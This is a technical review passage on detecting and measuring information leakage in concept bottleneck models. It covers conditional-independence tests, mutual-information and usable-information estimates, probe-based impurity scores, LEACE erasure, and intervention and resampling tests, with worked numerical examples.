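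*Local permutation tests for conditional independence* (2021) shows that if the conditioning variable takes M equally likely values, and M grows much faster than the fourth power of the number of examples, any valid test eventually detects real dependence no more often than it raises false alarms. For 10,000 examples, the fourth power is 10¹⁶, far below the roughly 5 × 10³³ combinations of 112 independent binary concepts.

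Real concepts are far from independent, so more images share the same combination of concept values, but these matches are not always useful. Koh and colleagues gave every bird of a species the same attributes, so their 112 attributes have at most 200 combinations, each shared by about 59 images. All the images in a group belong to the same species, so there is no label information left to leak. Recording attributes separately for each image would make a leak possible, but matches would again be scarce.

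### Assumptions that make a test possible

An evaluator who knows how the label depends on the concepts can run a valid test. They can draw artificial labels from that rule many times and check whether the readings are more strongly associated with the real labels than with nearly all of the artificial ones. An evaluator can realistically know the rule for computer-generated data, but rarely for medical data.

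Shah and Peters offer a test with a weaker requirement, the generalised covariance measure (GCM). For a single reading and a numerical label, the evaluator:

1. Predicts the reading from the concepts, and separately predicts the label from the concepts.
2. Multiplies the two prediction errors for each example, giving a product R.
3. Computes T = √n · (average of R) / (standard deviation of R), where n is the number of examples.

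If there is no leak and the predictions are good enough, T follows a standard normal distribution, so a value beyond ±1.96 is evidence of a leak at the 5% level. The predictions are good enough if the product of the two models' mean squared errors, measured against the true averages for each set of concept values, shrinks faster than 1/n. As a rough guide, with 10,000 examples both errors should be well below 0.01.

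The GCM misses any leak in which the products average out to zero. In the running example, the higher reading of each pair occurs when U = 1, so every product is positive. If the readings 0.1 and 0.2 are swapped, the interface still leaks 1 bit, but the products are positive when C = 1 and negative when C = 0, and they average to zero. As a partial remedy, Shah and Peters suggest testing many transformed versions of the readings and using the largest result, with a stricter threshold to match. The evaluator has to choose the transformations without looking at the data. Reversing the sign of the reading whenever C = 0 would reveal this leak.

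Testing the prediction errors for any kind of dependence can cause false alarms. For example, if large bone spurs make both the reading and the label harder to predict, the two errors will tend to be large for the same patients even if the reading leaks nothing.

### Networks without noise

The broadest definition of leakage, I(Ĉ_j;X|C_j), is a problem even before anyone tries to estimate it, because most encoders add no noise, so the same image always gives the same reading. *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) shows that in a noise-free network whose activation functions always increase, as the sigmoid does, the mutual information between the input and a layer is infinite if the input is continuous and constant if it is discrete. Each discrete input typically has its own output, so the output identifies the input and the mutual information equals the input's entropy,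 whatever the network has learned.

Early studies avoided this problem by sorting the outputs into bins. *Opening the Black Box of Deep Neural Networks via Information* (2017) used 4,096 equally likely input patterns and divided the output range of each neuron into 30 equal intervals. If every pattern has its own output, the layer carries exactly 12 bits about the input throughout training. The binned estimate would then fall below 12 bits whenever some outputs share a bin, even though the layer has lost no information. *Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (2022) describes a later proof that the binned estimate measures how closely the outputs cluster.

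The choice of bins can determine the result. With 10,000 images, very narrow bins put each image in its own bin and give an estimate of 13.3 bits, while a single wide bin gives zero for the same network. *Adaptive Estimators Show Information Compression in Deep Neural Networks* (2019) compared fixed bins with bins that adapt to the spread of the outputs, and found that fixed bins consistently showed less information loss during training.

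*On Information Plane Analyses of Neural Network Classifiers* (2020), a review of this research, calls estimating information about the input in noise-free networks "problematic, if not futile". It gives a more favorable assessment of estimating information about the label, which is finite because the number of classes is finite.

But a finite quantity can also be uninformative. Suppose each image that can occur produces a different reading, which is plausible for 112 unrounded numbers. An unlimited decoder could then identify the image from the reading and work out everything the image reveals about the label. I(Y;Ĉ|C) would equal its ceiling, I(Y;X|C), for every such model, however well it was trained. Any measured difference between two of these models would be a difference in usable information, which is the information a particular class of decoders can extract. Usable information may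 be the more relevant quantity, since the head is also a limited decoder. A leakage figure for a soft interface should therefore come with a description of the classifiers used to estimate it.

Adding noise to the readings makes the exact quantity finite and sensitive to training, but the answer then depends on how much noise is added. In the running example, bell-shaped noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 leaves the readings with almost the full bit of information about U once C is known. A standard deviation of 0.05 leaves 0.49 bits, and 0.2 leaves 0.04 bits.

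*Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* requires the noise to be part of the network's normal operation, so that the head receives the same noisy readings that the evaluator measures. If noise is added only for the measurement, the estimate describes a different system from the one in use. The same applies to rounding. *Information Bottleneck* (2021) calculates exact mutual information for low-precision networks, whose values are already rounded in use, so it doesn't need to choose bins for the analysis.

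### A near-zero score from a model that bypasses its concepts

Even an accurate estimate can mislead if the decision doesn't depend on the readings. This happened in the 2026 benchmark *Measuring What Matters* with the energy-based model (ECBM), which predicts the label from the image. The benchmark uses pictures of fictional robots of two types, with 7,680 possible robots in all. A known rule gives the probability of each type from eight body parts. For the leakage comparison, the concept list covered only six of the ten foot shapes. Every foot concept was false for the 40% of test robots that had one of the other four shapes.

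The ECBM had a CTL of 0.0017 and an ICL of 0.0000, compared with 0.0523 and 0.0124 for a plain CBM. The ECBM switches to predicting from the concepts only when someone corrects one.

To show the effect of the switch, the researchers also "corrected" each model with its own rounded answers, so that no concept changed. On the robots they intervened on, the ECBM's accuracy fell by 6.0 points, and by 44.5 points when the concept labels came from an automatic system. The plain CBM's accuracy didn't change with the original concept list, which suggests that its head gained nothing from the finer detail in its readings. Yet its CTL was about thirty times the ECBM's. CTL measures what the readings contain, so it can be lower for a model that doesn't use its concepts than for one that uses them properly.

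These scores come from a single training run, and runs can vary widely. In another experiment in the paper, the researchers trained a concept embedding model four times, and each time trained a classifier to tell from its concept vectors whether a robot's foot was pointed or flat. On foot shapes missing from the training data, the classifier's accuracy ranged from 29.6% to 89.9%. The ECBM's low scores follow from its design, so they would probably recur in other runs. But another run might easily reverse the small difference in CTL between the concept embedding model (0.098) and the probabilistic one (0.108).

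The benchmark would allow a stricter test of leakage measures. Because the rule and every possible robot are known, an evaluator could calculate H(Y|C) exactly and remove the concept-only classifier's error from the two-classifier estimate. The paper doesn't do this, and reports CTL and ICL without comparing them with a known amount of leakage.

### Checks that make an estimate credible

A good first check uses data on which leakage is zero by construction. The evaluator keeps the real concepts and readings but replaces the labels with artificial ones, drawn from a rule that uses only the true concepts. An estimate clearly above zero is then an error, most likely from a poor concept-only classifier. The rule should be at least as complicated as the real relationship probably is, or the test will be too easy. A hard, independently trained model is a less reliable zero-leakage reference, because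 its mistakes can still carry information about the label.

Makonnen and colleagues didn't include a case with zero leakage. In every setting, the features that fed the leak outnumbered the concepts. Their results therefore don't show whether the estimates reach zero when the leak disappears.

The next check is to plant a leak of known size. For example, the evaluator can replace the label with a fair coin flip, round all the readings to two decimals, and generate a hidden bit that matches the coin 90% of the time. Adding 0.003 to one reading whenever the hidden bit is 1 then leaks 0.53 bits about the coin. If the method's estimate is only 0.1 bits, a result near zero on the real labels is only very weak evidence that the interface doesn't leak. The evaluator can repeat the test with larger shifts, or split the bit between two readings as in Case B, to see which kinds of leak the method can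 detect.

Using several estimators also helps, but their agreement is weak evidence if they tend to err in the same direction, as MINE and InfoNCE do. When the evaluator knows H(Y|C) accurately, every combined classifier gives an estimate that is too low on average, so the highest estimate is the best one. To avoid picking a lucky result, the evaluator should choose the classifier on validation data and report its estimate on test data. Rounding can't add information, so if the estimate is higher for rounded readings than for unrounded ones by more than sampling error, the classifier is missing some of the information in the unrounded readings.

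The results can vary between training runs of both the model and the estimator. Evaluators should therefore train each with several random seeds and report the two kinds of variation separately.

Confidence intervals that hold for every distribution tend to be too wide to be useful. For an interface with only eight possible readings and two labels, a formula in *Confidence Intervals for the Mutual Information* (2013) gives a margin of about ±0.7 bits from 10,000 examples, although the label can't contain more than 1 bit. The paper also gives a tighter version that uses the observed frequencies. With two trained classifiers, an evaluator can calculate the difference between their log losses on each test example, then the standard error of the average difference. This gives a much narrower interval, but it accounts only for the random choice of test examples. If the combined classifier can't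 detect the leak, the interval may be narrow and centred on zero even when the leak is large.

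## What do probes find in the interface?

A leakage measurement made with trained classifiers depends on what they can extract. Probing makes that dependence explicit. The evaluator trains a separate model, called a probe, to predict some property from the readings, and treats success as evidence that the readings contain the property.

### Information that a given reader can use

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, define information relative to a reader with limited abilities. The evaluator first chooses a family V of permitted predictors, such as all linear classifiers. The uncertainty that remains about a label Y, given the reading, is the lowest expected log loss that any member of V can reach:

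H_V(Y|Ĉ) = min over f in V of the average of −log₂ f[Ĉ](Y).

H_V(Y|∅) is the same quantity for predictors that receive no reading and so give the same probabilities every time. The usable information is the difference:

I_V(Ĉ→Y) = H_V(Y|∅) − H_V(Y|Ĉ).

If V contains every possible function, this is ordinary mutual information. V must include predictors that ignore the reading so that the difference can't be negative.

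Encrypted text can have high mutual information with something but contain almost no usable information about it. Suppose someone intercepts messages about an opponent's plans, encrypted with RSA, a common method whose encryption key is public. With unlimited computing power they could decrypt the messages, so the encrypted text has the same mutual information with the plans as the plain text. But a language-processing program that can't break the encryption can extract almost nothing about the plans, so the usable information is close to zero. Decrypting the messages raises the usable information, although no processing can raise the mutual information.

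An interface could in principle carry a message in the same way, using a code that the head has learned but the evaluator's probes can't read. A probe result near zero therefore applies only to readers in V, so V should include readers at least as capable as the head.

Limiting the readers makes estimation easier. Xu and colleagues prove that an estimate from N examples lies, with probability at least 1 − 2δ, within

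4R + 2B · √(2 ln(1/δ) / N)

of the true usable information in nats. B is a limit on the size of any log-probability, and R measures how well V can fit pure noise on N examples. For a yes-or-no label, 10,000 examples and predicted probabilities between 1% and 99%, the second term alone is 0.36 bits at 95% confidence. That is a wide margin for a quantity of at most 1 bit, but it holds for every distribution and shrinks as the sample grows. Soft readings have no general guarantee of this kind for mutual information.

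### Why the probe needs the true concept

In the running example, the readings 0.9 and 0.2 mean U = 1, and 0.8 and 0.1 mean U = 0. A linear probe that receives only the reading can reach at most 75% accuracy, like the head with a single cut-off. If the probe can assign any probability to each side, a cut-off at 0.15 extracts 0.31 bits. This is more than the 0.19 bits that the accuracy alone establishes, because a reading of 0.1 always means U = 0. Ordinary logistic regression extracts only about 0.01 bits and is right half the time, because its probability has to change smoothly with the reading, so the lowest log loss comes from a cut-off at 0.5.

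If the probe also receives the true concept, it can subtract 0.7·C from the reading, as the combined classifier did earlier. Logistic regression then predicts U correctly every time, extracting the full bit. A probe that receives only the true concept does no better than chance. The leak was always linear, but the probe first has to remove the difference between "present" and "absent", which is much larger than the difference between 0.8 and 0.9.

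A probe on the reading alone can also overstate leakage, because its success includes label information that the reading carries only through the concept. An evaluator should therefore give the probe both the reading and the intended content, and compare it with a probe from the same family that receives only the intended content:

I_V(Ĉ→Y|C) = H_V(Y|C) − H_V(Y|Ĉ,C).

*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) includes this conditional form, the information usable beyond a known variable. The two-classifier method of Makonnen and colleagues estimates the same quantity once the evaluator has fixed the kind of classifier.

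Conditional usable information can be positive even when I(Y;Ĉ|C) is zero. In the earlier example, where the label is c1 XOR c2 and a reading contains the answer, linear readers gain a full bit because they can't compute XOR from the true concepts. The true concepts still determine the label, so the gain shows only that the encoder has done part of the computation intended for the head.

*Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) describes a version of usable information for single examples, called pointwise information. It is the log-probability the probe assigns to the correct label with the reading, minus the log-probability without it. For the probe with its cut-off at 0.15, the values are 1 bit at a reading of 0.1, about 0.42 bits at 0.2 and 0.9, and −0.58 bits at 0.8, for an average of 0.31 bits. The value at 0.8 is negative because the reading makes the probe more confident in the wrong answer.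 An evaluator can use these values to find the images on which a leak is easiest to read. The average over a subgroup, such as one hospital's patients, is not the usable information for that subgroup, because a probe trained on those patients alone might learn a different rule.

### The oracle impurity score

Many published scores use probes without this comparison, or with only part of it. *Towards Robust Metrics for Concept Representation Evaluation* (Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues, 2023) proposed two such scores that researchers still use. Both measure information about one listed concept in the readings of other concepts.

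To calculate the oracle impurity score (OIS) for k concepts, the evaluator:

1. Trains a small non-linear probe to predict each true concept j from each reading i, and enters its test AUC in row i, column j of a table.
2. Makes a second table in the same way, using the true concepts in place of the readings.
3. Subtracts the second table from the first, squares the differences, adds them up, takes the square root and multiplies by 2/k.

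The result is twice the typical (root-mean-square) difference between the tables. The second table accounts for concepts that naturally occur together, such as black wings and black tails.

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues tested OIS on hand-constructed readings for five mildly related concepts. In the pure version, each reading was a random number between 0.95 and 1 if its concept was present, and between 0 and 0.05 if it was absent. In the impure version, they divided each range into 16 narrower ones to encode the other four concepts, so any single reading determined all five. OIS was 4.7% for the pure readings and 22.6% for the impure ones. They also tested four older scores from disentanglement research, which studies how to separate the independent factors behind an image. Three did not distinguish the two versions, and the fourth changed by less than half a point.

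The test shows that OIS can detect this kind of leak but misses most of it. With the correlations used in the test, a true concept predicts another with an AUC of about 0.58, while an impure reading contains enough information to predict it with an AUC of 1. Probes that extracted all of this information would have given an OIS of about 75%. The score of 22.6% corresponds to an AUC of roughly 0.71 for the other concepts, so the probes extracted only a small part of the leaked information.

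Squaring the differences causes another problem, since a reading that predicts too little counts the same as one that predicts too much. If the readings for two independent concepts are pure noise, they carry no information, but the OIS is 0.71 because neither reading predicts its own concept. This accounts for at least part of Parisini and colleagues' finding that OIS stays clearly above zero for hard, independently trained models. A hard model that gets each of three independent concepts wrong 10% of the time has an OIS of 0.12 even if its errors are random.

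It also weakens one of the original findings. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues trained CBMs of decreasing size and found that OIS rose while concept accuracy fell. They concluded that small networks have to mix concepts. They may be right, but the loss of accuracy would have raised OIS by itself.

Parisini and colleagues also object that OIS varies widely between training runs, which is why it couldn't separate their pairs of models that respond differently to corrections. Each entry in the tables comes from a trained probe with its own error, and squaring prevents positive and negative errors from cancelling. The 4.7% for pure readings corresponds to a typical AUC difference of 0.023 where there should be none. With 112 concepts, a reading that completely revealed one unrelated concept would by itself produce an OIS of only 0.9%, well below the 4.7% from noise.

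Finally, OIS covers only the listed concepts. The running example has one concept, and the reading predicts it perfectly, so the OIS is zero even though a full bit leaks.

### The niche impurity score

Information about a concept can also be spread over several readings, each too weak to reveal it alone. The niche impurity score (NIS) measures this. For each concept, the evaluator removes its "niche", the readings whose correlation with the concept exceeds a threshold, and measures how well a classifier predicts the concept from the rest. NIS is the classifier's AUC averaged over all concepts and over thresholds from 0 to 1. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models*, which uses both scores, interprets an NIS of 0.5 as no impurity.

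That interpretation doesn't fit the test on hand-made readings, where even the pure version had an NIS of 66.3%. The concepts were correlated, so four of them help to predict the fifth without any leak, and NIS doesn't subtract a second table to correct for this. The impure version scored 72.4%, so only about six points separate readings that contain nothing extra from readings that contain everything.

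NIS also rises when the interface's concept readings are less accurate. At a high enough threshold, even a concept's own reading falls outside the niche, so the classifier can use it. If a hard reading of a balanced concept is right 90% of the time, its correlation with the concept is 0.8. Even with independent concepts and random errors, the classifier then has an AUC of 0.5 at thresholds below 0.8 and 0.9 at thresholds above it, which makes NIS 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.58. At 80% accuracy, NIS is 0.62. Parisini and colleagues reported high NIS values for hard models and found that NIS tended to fall as leakage rose.

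The score can also miss real leaks. It is computed by masking the niche in a classifier trained on all the readings, instead of training a new classifier without the niche. A classifier that has learned to depend on a concept's own reading may predict the concept poorly from the other readings, even if they contain the answer. In experiments by Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, NIS did not detect the impurities that OIS found in a logit model on 3dshapes. They suggest that the harder task made both soft and logit models spread information across their readings.

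*Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?* (2024) describes a failure that neither score detects, in which a network may predict one object's colour partly from another object's pixels. The paper compared networks of different depths on images of two objects, and both scores indicated no impurity even in networks that depended heavily on the wrong region. If the readings match the true concepts on ordinary images, they contain no extra information for a probe to find. Detecting the dependence requires changing the other region and checking whether the reading changes.

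### LEAK and the contribution of irrelevant concepts

Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025), in *If Concept Bottlenecks Are the Question, Are Foundation Models the Answer?*, use probes that predict the task label. They wanted to know what happens when a vision-language model, which handles both images and text, supplies the concept labels in place of human experts. Their score, LEAK, starts from an old idea: concepts that are irrelevant to the task shouldn't help to predict the label. The evaluator sorts the k concepts by how strongly their true values correlate with the label, weakest first. For each ℓ from 1 to k, the evaluator trains one linear classifier on the readings of the first ℓ concepts and another on their true values, and compares F1 scores (a measure of accuracy that balances false alarms against misses):

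gap_ℓ = F1(readings) − F1(true concepts),

LEAK = average of max(gap_ℓ, 0) / (1 − average F1 of the true concepts).

They applied it to a CBM trained on expert labels and four models trained with help from vision-language models. LaBo and LF-CBM use similarity scores between images and concept descriptions, VLG-CBM uses an object detector, and "Naïve" uses a model's answers about whether each concept is present. The tasks were to detect a red pill-shaped object in Shapes3D, to predict the recorded gender of celebrities from 39 other attributes in CelebA, and to name bird species. Each cell lists LEAK, concept AUC and label F1, in that order, averaged over five runs.

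| Model | Shapes3D | CelebA | Birds |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBM, expert labels | 0.18 / 0.99 / 0.99 | 0.41 / 0.75 / 0.95 | 0.10 / 0.91 / 0.69 |
| Naïve | 0.14 / 0.17 / 0.54 | 0.99 / 0.51 / 0.95 | 0.02 / 0.43 / 0.66 |
| LaBo | 0.81 / 0.31 / 0.76 | 0.42 / 0.38 / 0.97 | 0.01 / 0.25 / 0.27 |
| LF-CBM | 0.64 / 0.31 / 0.96 | 0.53 / 0.41 / 0.99 | 0.01 / 0.25 / 0.68 |
| VLG-CBM | 0.06 / 0.24 / 0.52 | 0.92 / 0.32 / 0.98 | 0.02 / 0.79 / 0.60 |

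On Shapes3D, the CBM leaks even though its concepts are almost perfect, and LF-CBM predicts the label nearly as well as the CBM despite having very poor concepts. On CelebA, every model's readings predicted the label better than the true concepts did, even when all 39 true concepts were included. Debole and colleagues infer that the readings contain details outside the concept list, such as text in the photograph.

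Two sets of figures look doubtful. A concept AUC of 0.17 would mean that the readings usually rank images in reverse order, since random guessing gives 0.5, so these values may be on another scale. The second doubtful figure is a LEAK of 0.99 for CelebA, where Debole and colleagues report no negative gaps. When no gap is negative, a LEAK of 0.99 means that classifiers on subsets of the readings had an average F1 of at least 0.99. The Naïve model reached only 0.95 with all 39 readings, so either the LEAK figure or the formula is probably wrong.

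LEAK compares the readings with the intended content, but it never gives a classifier both. In the running example, its classifier could do no better than the single cut-off. Like CTL, it can also miss a leak when a concept is badly learned. This may have happened in the bird results. LF-CBM identifies species almost as well as the expert CBM, although its readings barely match the attributes, so the readings must carry information about the species under the wrong names. But Parisini and colleagues found that a head with only 22 true attributes reached 83.6% accuracy, so the true concepts probably predict species better than the readings do for most values of ℓ, and LEAK counts those gaps as zero. If so, a LEAK of 0.01 is compatible with readings that don't measure the concepts they are named after.

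Another limit, which Debole and colleagues point out, is that LEAK can be zero when one concept is mixed into another's reading non-linearly, because a linear classifier may be unable to use it. Most of these models have linear heads, so a linear classifier is a reasonable way to measure what the head could use. It is less suitable for claims about everything in the readings.

They also report OIS, but they calculate it from a random forest's relevance scores instead of AUCs and omit the square root. Their values therefore aren't comparable with those of Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues.

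Schoen, Abeloos and Herbin (2025), in *Measuring and Addressing Information Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models*, also start from irrelevant concepts but look at their effect on the decision. They say leakage occurs when relevant information doesn't support a decision, and measure it with the Irrelevant Concept Contribution (ICC). They call ICC the first metric to quantify leakage in CBMs directly, although OIS, CTL and LEAK all came earlier. After comparing designs and training methods, they conclude that a model using only relevant concepts that contribute positively to the decision can match the best image classifiers on commonly used datasets.

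This is a different sense of "leakage". If a concept is irrelevant to the task but the encoder reads it perfectly and the head gives it some weight, I(Y;Ĉ|C) is zero, but the decision fails their criterion. A reading of a relevant concept can also carry a hidden bit, which a score confined to irrelevant concepts would miss. High accuracy with relevant concepts alone therefore doesn't show that their readings are free of hidden information.

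### When the probe learns the task itself

A powerful probe can predict a property correctly for reasons that have little to do with how the readings represent it. Suppose the readings identify a bird's species, and the evaluator wants to know whether they also encode its habitat. The probe can memorise the habitat of each of 200 species, then give the right answer for new photographs of those species.

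John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed a check for this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019), a study of grammatical information in language models. Their control task gives every word in the vocabulary a fixed random label. The labels follow no rule, so a probe can learn them only by memorising them. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. Hewitt and Liang found that popular neural-network probes had low selectivity, and that ranking layers by selectivity could reverse their ranking by accuracy. In the language model ELMo, probes on the first layer were slightly more accurate at identifying parts of speech, but probes on the second layer were considerably more selective.

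For the birds, an evaluator could toss a coin for each species and train the same probe to predict the result. If the probe gets habitat right 95% of the time and the coin tosses 93%, it has probably memorised both. Such low selectivity is a reason to doubt that the encoder represents habitat as such, but it doesn't make the interface safe, because the readings still identify the species and a head as powerful as the probe could also memorise each species' habitat.

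Elena Voita and Ivan Titov measure the effort of extraction in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020). They imagine two people who both have the readings, only one of whom has the labels, and count the bits needed to send the labels to the other. In their online method, the sender divides n examples into blocks that end at t₁, t₂ and so on up to n. The first block costs log₂ K bits per label, where K is the number of possible labels. Both people then train the same probe on the labels sent so far, and use its predictions to compress the next block:

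L = t₁ log₂ K − Σ_i log₂ p_i(labels in block i + 1),

where p_i is the probe trained on the first i blocks. A property that is easy to read has a short code because the probe learns it early. Suppose two probes both reach 95% accuracy on 10,000 yes-or-no labels, one after 100 examples and the other after 5,000, and each guesses until then. Their codes are about 2,900 and 6,400 bits long, although their final accuracies are identical. Voita and Titov repeated the comparison with control tasks and found that random labels had much longer codes even when the probes learned them accurately. Code lengths also changed less than accuracy did with the size and random seed of the probe.

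An evaluator still needs the true concepts as a baseline. The evaluator can compute the code length from the concepts alone, then from the concepts and readings together, and treat the reduction as evidence of a leak. The reduction depends on both how much information leaks and how quickly a probe can learn to use it, so a leak encoded in a complicated way may reduce the code length only a little even if it carries a full bit.

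### Erasing a leak from linear readers

An evaluator who finds unwanted information, such as the hospital where an X-ray was taken, may want to remove it from the readings. Nora Belrose, David Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) give a method with a proof in *LEACE* (least-squares concept erasure). They show that a linear predictor trained with log loss, or any other convex loss, can do no better than a constant guess exactly when the readings have the same average for every value of the property. LEACE makes the smallest change, in average squared distance, that achieves this:

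r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − μ).

Here μ is the average reading. W rescales the readings so that they are uncorrelated and have equal variance, P selects the directions that vary with the unwanted property, and W⁺ reverses the rescaling.

In the running example, the average reading is 0.55 when U = 1 and 0.45 when U = 0. The interface has only one number, so LEACE replaces every reading with 0.5 and erases the concept along with the leak. If the interface had a second number for U alone, LEACE would erase only that number. Erasing the task label is usually a bad idea too, because the intended concepts also predict the label, and LEACE would remove the part of them that predicts it.

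The guarantee concerns averages, and information can remain when the averages match. In the swapped version of the running example that the GCM missed, 0.9 and 0.1 mean U = 1, while 0.8 and 0.2 mean U = 0. Both groups average 0.5, so LEACE changes nothing. Logistic regression extracts exactly zero bits, as the theorem implies. But a single cut-off set by hand at 0.85 gets U right 75% of the time, because the theorem covers convex losses and the error rate isn't convex. A head with a hidden layer can place two cut-offs, at 0.15 and 0.85, and recover U every time.

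## What do interventions show about the use of leaked information?

Probes and information estimates measure what information the readings contain, but not how the head uses it. In the running example, three heads received the same 1-bit leak, but one did not use it, one used part of it and one depended on it completely. To tell such heads apart, an evaluator has to alter the readings and measure how the output changes.

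### Correction

A correction replaces a reading with the standard value for the true concept, usually 1 for "present" and 0 for "absent". In the running example, 0.9 and 0.8 both become 1, and 0.2 and 0.1 both become 0. The head with three cut-offs then outputs 1 whenever the concept is present and 0 whenever it is absent. Because the label is unrelated to the concept, the head's accuracy falls from 100% to 50%. Every reading already rounded to the true value, so the corrections only removed the differences within each pair of readings. The head must have depended on those differences.

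The same reasoning applies to real models. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) explains that corrections can lower a leaky model's accuracy because they replace the readings with exactly the intended information, removing anything else the head was using.

The change of scale in logit models mentioned earlier can also lower accuracy. Espinosa Zarlenga corrects these models with values such as +5 and −5, which makes a false alarm less likely, but any fixed value is still a guess at the scale the head was trained on.

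### Resampling

Resampling avoids the guess by using readings that the encoder really produced. The evaluator:

1. Groups the test inputs by their true concept values.
2. Picks, for each input, another input from the same group at random, and gives the head that input's full list of readings.
3. Compares the head's accuracy before and after the swap, always against the original input's label.

The swap keeps the intended content, because both inputs have the same concepts, but breaks any link between the surplus and the label. In the running example, an input with the concept present receives 0.9 or 0.8 with equal chance, whatever its label. Accuracy falls from 100% to 50% for the head with three cut-offs and from 75% to 50% for the head with one, and stays at 50% for the head that rounds first. These drops of 50, 25 and 0 points match how much each head relied on the same leak.

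If nothing leaks about the label, I(Y;Ĉ|C) is zero, and the readings and labels are independent within each group. Swapping readings inside a group then leaves the joint distribution of concepts, readings and labels unchanged, so the expected accuracy doesn't change. This holds on any numerical scale, and even if the encoder makes random mistakes, since the swapped readings contain the same mistakes equally often. A drop in accuracy larger than sampling error therefore shows both that label information leaks and that this information improves the head's accuracy.

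Like the shuffling tests for conditional independence, this test needs several inputs with the same concept values. All 112 bird attributes together already identify the species, so the test gives no information about it when they are all known. With a shorter list, such as 22 attributes, several species can share the same values.

Swapping the whole list also misses leakage between concepts. In Case A, where the label is c1 OR c2 and ĉ1 reveals the label, two inputs with the same concepts have the same readings, so the swap changes nothing. The evaluator can instead swap ĉ1 alone, among inputs with the same c1. The accuracy of a head that relies only on ĉ1 falls to 75%, while a head that combines c1 and c2 as intended stays at 100%. But swapping one reading can create combinations of readings that never occur in ordinary use, so this test lacks the whole-list swap's guarantee against false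 alarms.

Parisini and colleagues found a similar pattern when they trained models on the same label rule. At λ = 0.01, the reading for the first concept strongly predicted both the label and the other concept, and its distribution looked more like the label's than the first concept's. This model also responded worse to corrections than one trained at λ = 1. A hard model improved steadily as they corrected more concepts.

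### The intervention score

Accuracy after correction is hard to judge on its own, because no head can reach 100% if the concept set is incomplete. The intervention score of Parisini and colleagues allows for this by comparing the model's head with a fresh one:

S_int = A_ref − A_corr,

where A_ref is the accuracy of a new head trained on the true concepts and A_corr is that of the model's own head when it receives them.

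In the running example, the score is zero even though the leak supplied all of the model's accuracy above chance. A head trained on the true concept can only guess, so A_ref is 50%, and the leaky head also gets 50% after correction. An evaluator should therefore also report the drop from the model's ordinary accuracy, here 50 points.

*Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* defines leakage by a different comparison, which needs no intervention:

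Λ = max(A_model − A_best, 0),

where A_model is the model's ordinary accuracy and A_best is that of the best possible predictor using the true concepts. In the running example Λ is 50 points. But it is always zero when the concepts determine the label, because A_best is then 100%. This was so for the two 3dshapes models that got every label right, one of which had an intervention score of 0.674. Λ is therefore more useful for incomplete concept sets, and the intervention score for complete ones.

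If a model fails after its interface is fully corrected, that is good evidence of leakage, provided the evaluator has ruled out a change of scale. Success is not evidence that the model doesn't leak, and embedding models are the clearest example of this.

### Why leaky embedding models pass

A concept embedding model (CEM) mixes its "present" and "absent" vectors for each concept, v⁺ and v⁻, according to the displayed probability p. The head receives

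p · v⁺ + (1 − p) · v⁻.

A correction sets p to 1 or 0 but does not change the two vectors the encoder computed. In an embedding version of the running example, v⁺ could be (1, U) and v⁻ could be (0, U). Correcting the concept changes the first number but not U, so accuracy stays at 100%. Resampling replaces the whole vector with one from another input, and accuracy falls to 50%.

A successful intervention is even less informative when the model was trained with interventions. Concept embedding models (CEMs) usually receive random corrections during training, so the head is trained on the same operation that the evaluator later uses as a test. In Espinosa Zarlenga's bird experiments, each concept was corrected with a probability of 25%. Parisini and colleagues suggest that mechanisms like alignment leakage, in which a correction selects the more informative vector, may also help explain why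 CEMs respond so well to corrections.

They contrast this with CEMs trained without random corrections, which barely respond to being corrected, and infer that the vectors may represent the concept itself only weakly. Espinosa Zarlenga also found that correcting such a model raised its accuracy only slightly, even with all 112 bird attributes.

Another approach is to compare correct interventions with deliberately incorrect ones, on the reasoning that a head that bypasses its concepts should respond little to either. *Concept Labels Are Not Enough* (2025) does this and reports that, with every concept set to the wrong value, a design called LDCBM lost more accuracy than a CEM. The paper treats the larger loss as a sign of less bypassing, but calls it responsiveness and doesn't claim to measure leakage directly. That caution is justified, because the head with three cut-offs in the running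 example also loses half its accuracy when given wrong values, although its answers depend entirely on the leak. In a CEM with alignment leakage, a wrong value selects the less informative vector, so accuracy can fall for reasons unrelated to the concept's meaning.

### The case for benign leakage

If leaky models can respond well to corrections, leakage may not be the problem that most researchers take it for. Espinosa Zarlenga, who considers some leakage necessary when concept sets are incomplete, argues that designers should control where it goes instead of trying to remove it. He divides each concept's representation Ĉ_i into a part C̄_i, which a correction overwrites, and a remainder R_i. Leakage is benign if it meets two conditions:

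- **Sufficiency:** I(Y;R|C) ≈ I(Y;X|C).
- **Localisation:** I(Y;C̄_i|R_i,Ĉ₋ᵢ) ≈ I(Y;C_i|C₋ᵢ).

R stands for all the remainders together, and the subscript −i means "all concepts except i". Sufficiency requires the remainders to carry all the label information that the concepts lack. Label leakage can be at most I(Y;X|C), so a model that meets this condition leaks about as much as possible by Makonnen and colleagues' measure.

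Localisation requires the part that a correction overwrites to add as much information about the label as the true concept would. If the remainder held a second copy of the concept, the overwritable part would add nothing, and the head could use the copy instead of the corrected value. The original running example can't meet both conditions, because a single number carries both the concept and the hidden bit. Giving U its own number would satisfy both conditions.

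To encourage sufficiency, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a penalty, L_int, equal to the average label loss when every concept has its true value. The head then receives C and R, and the lowest loss any head can reach is

H(Y|C,R) = H(Y|C) − I(Y;R|C).

H(Y|C) depends only on the data, so lowering the loss means raising I(Y;R|C) towards its upper bound. The proof assumes that a correction replaces the concept part and leaves the remainder unchanged, which already presupposes some of the separation between the two.

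He has no direct way to train for localisation. He hypothesises that L_int encourages it indirectly because neural networks tend to learn simple solutions, and sending a concept once, in the place where corrections arrive, is simpler than encoding it a second time elsewhere.

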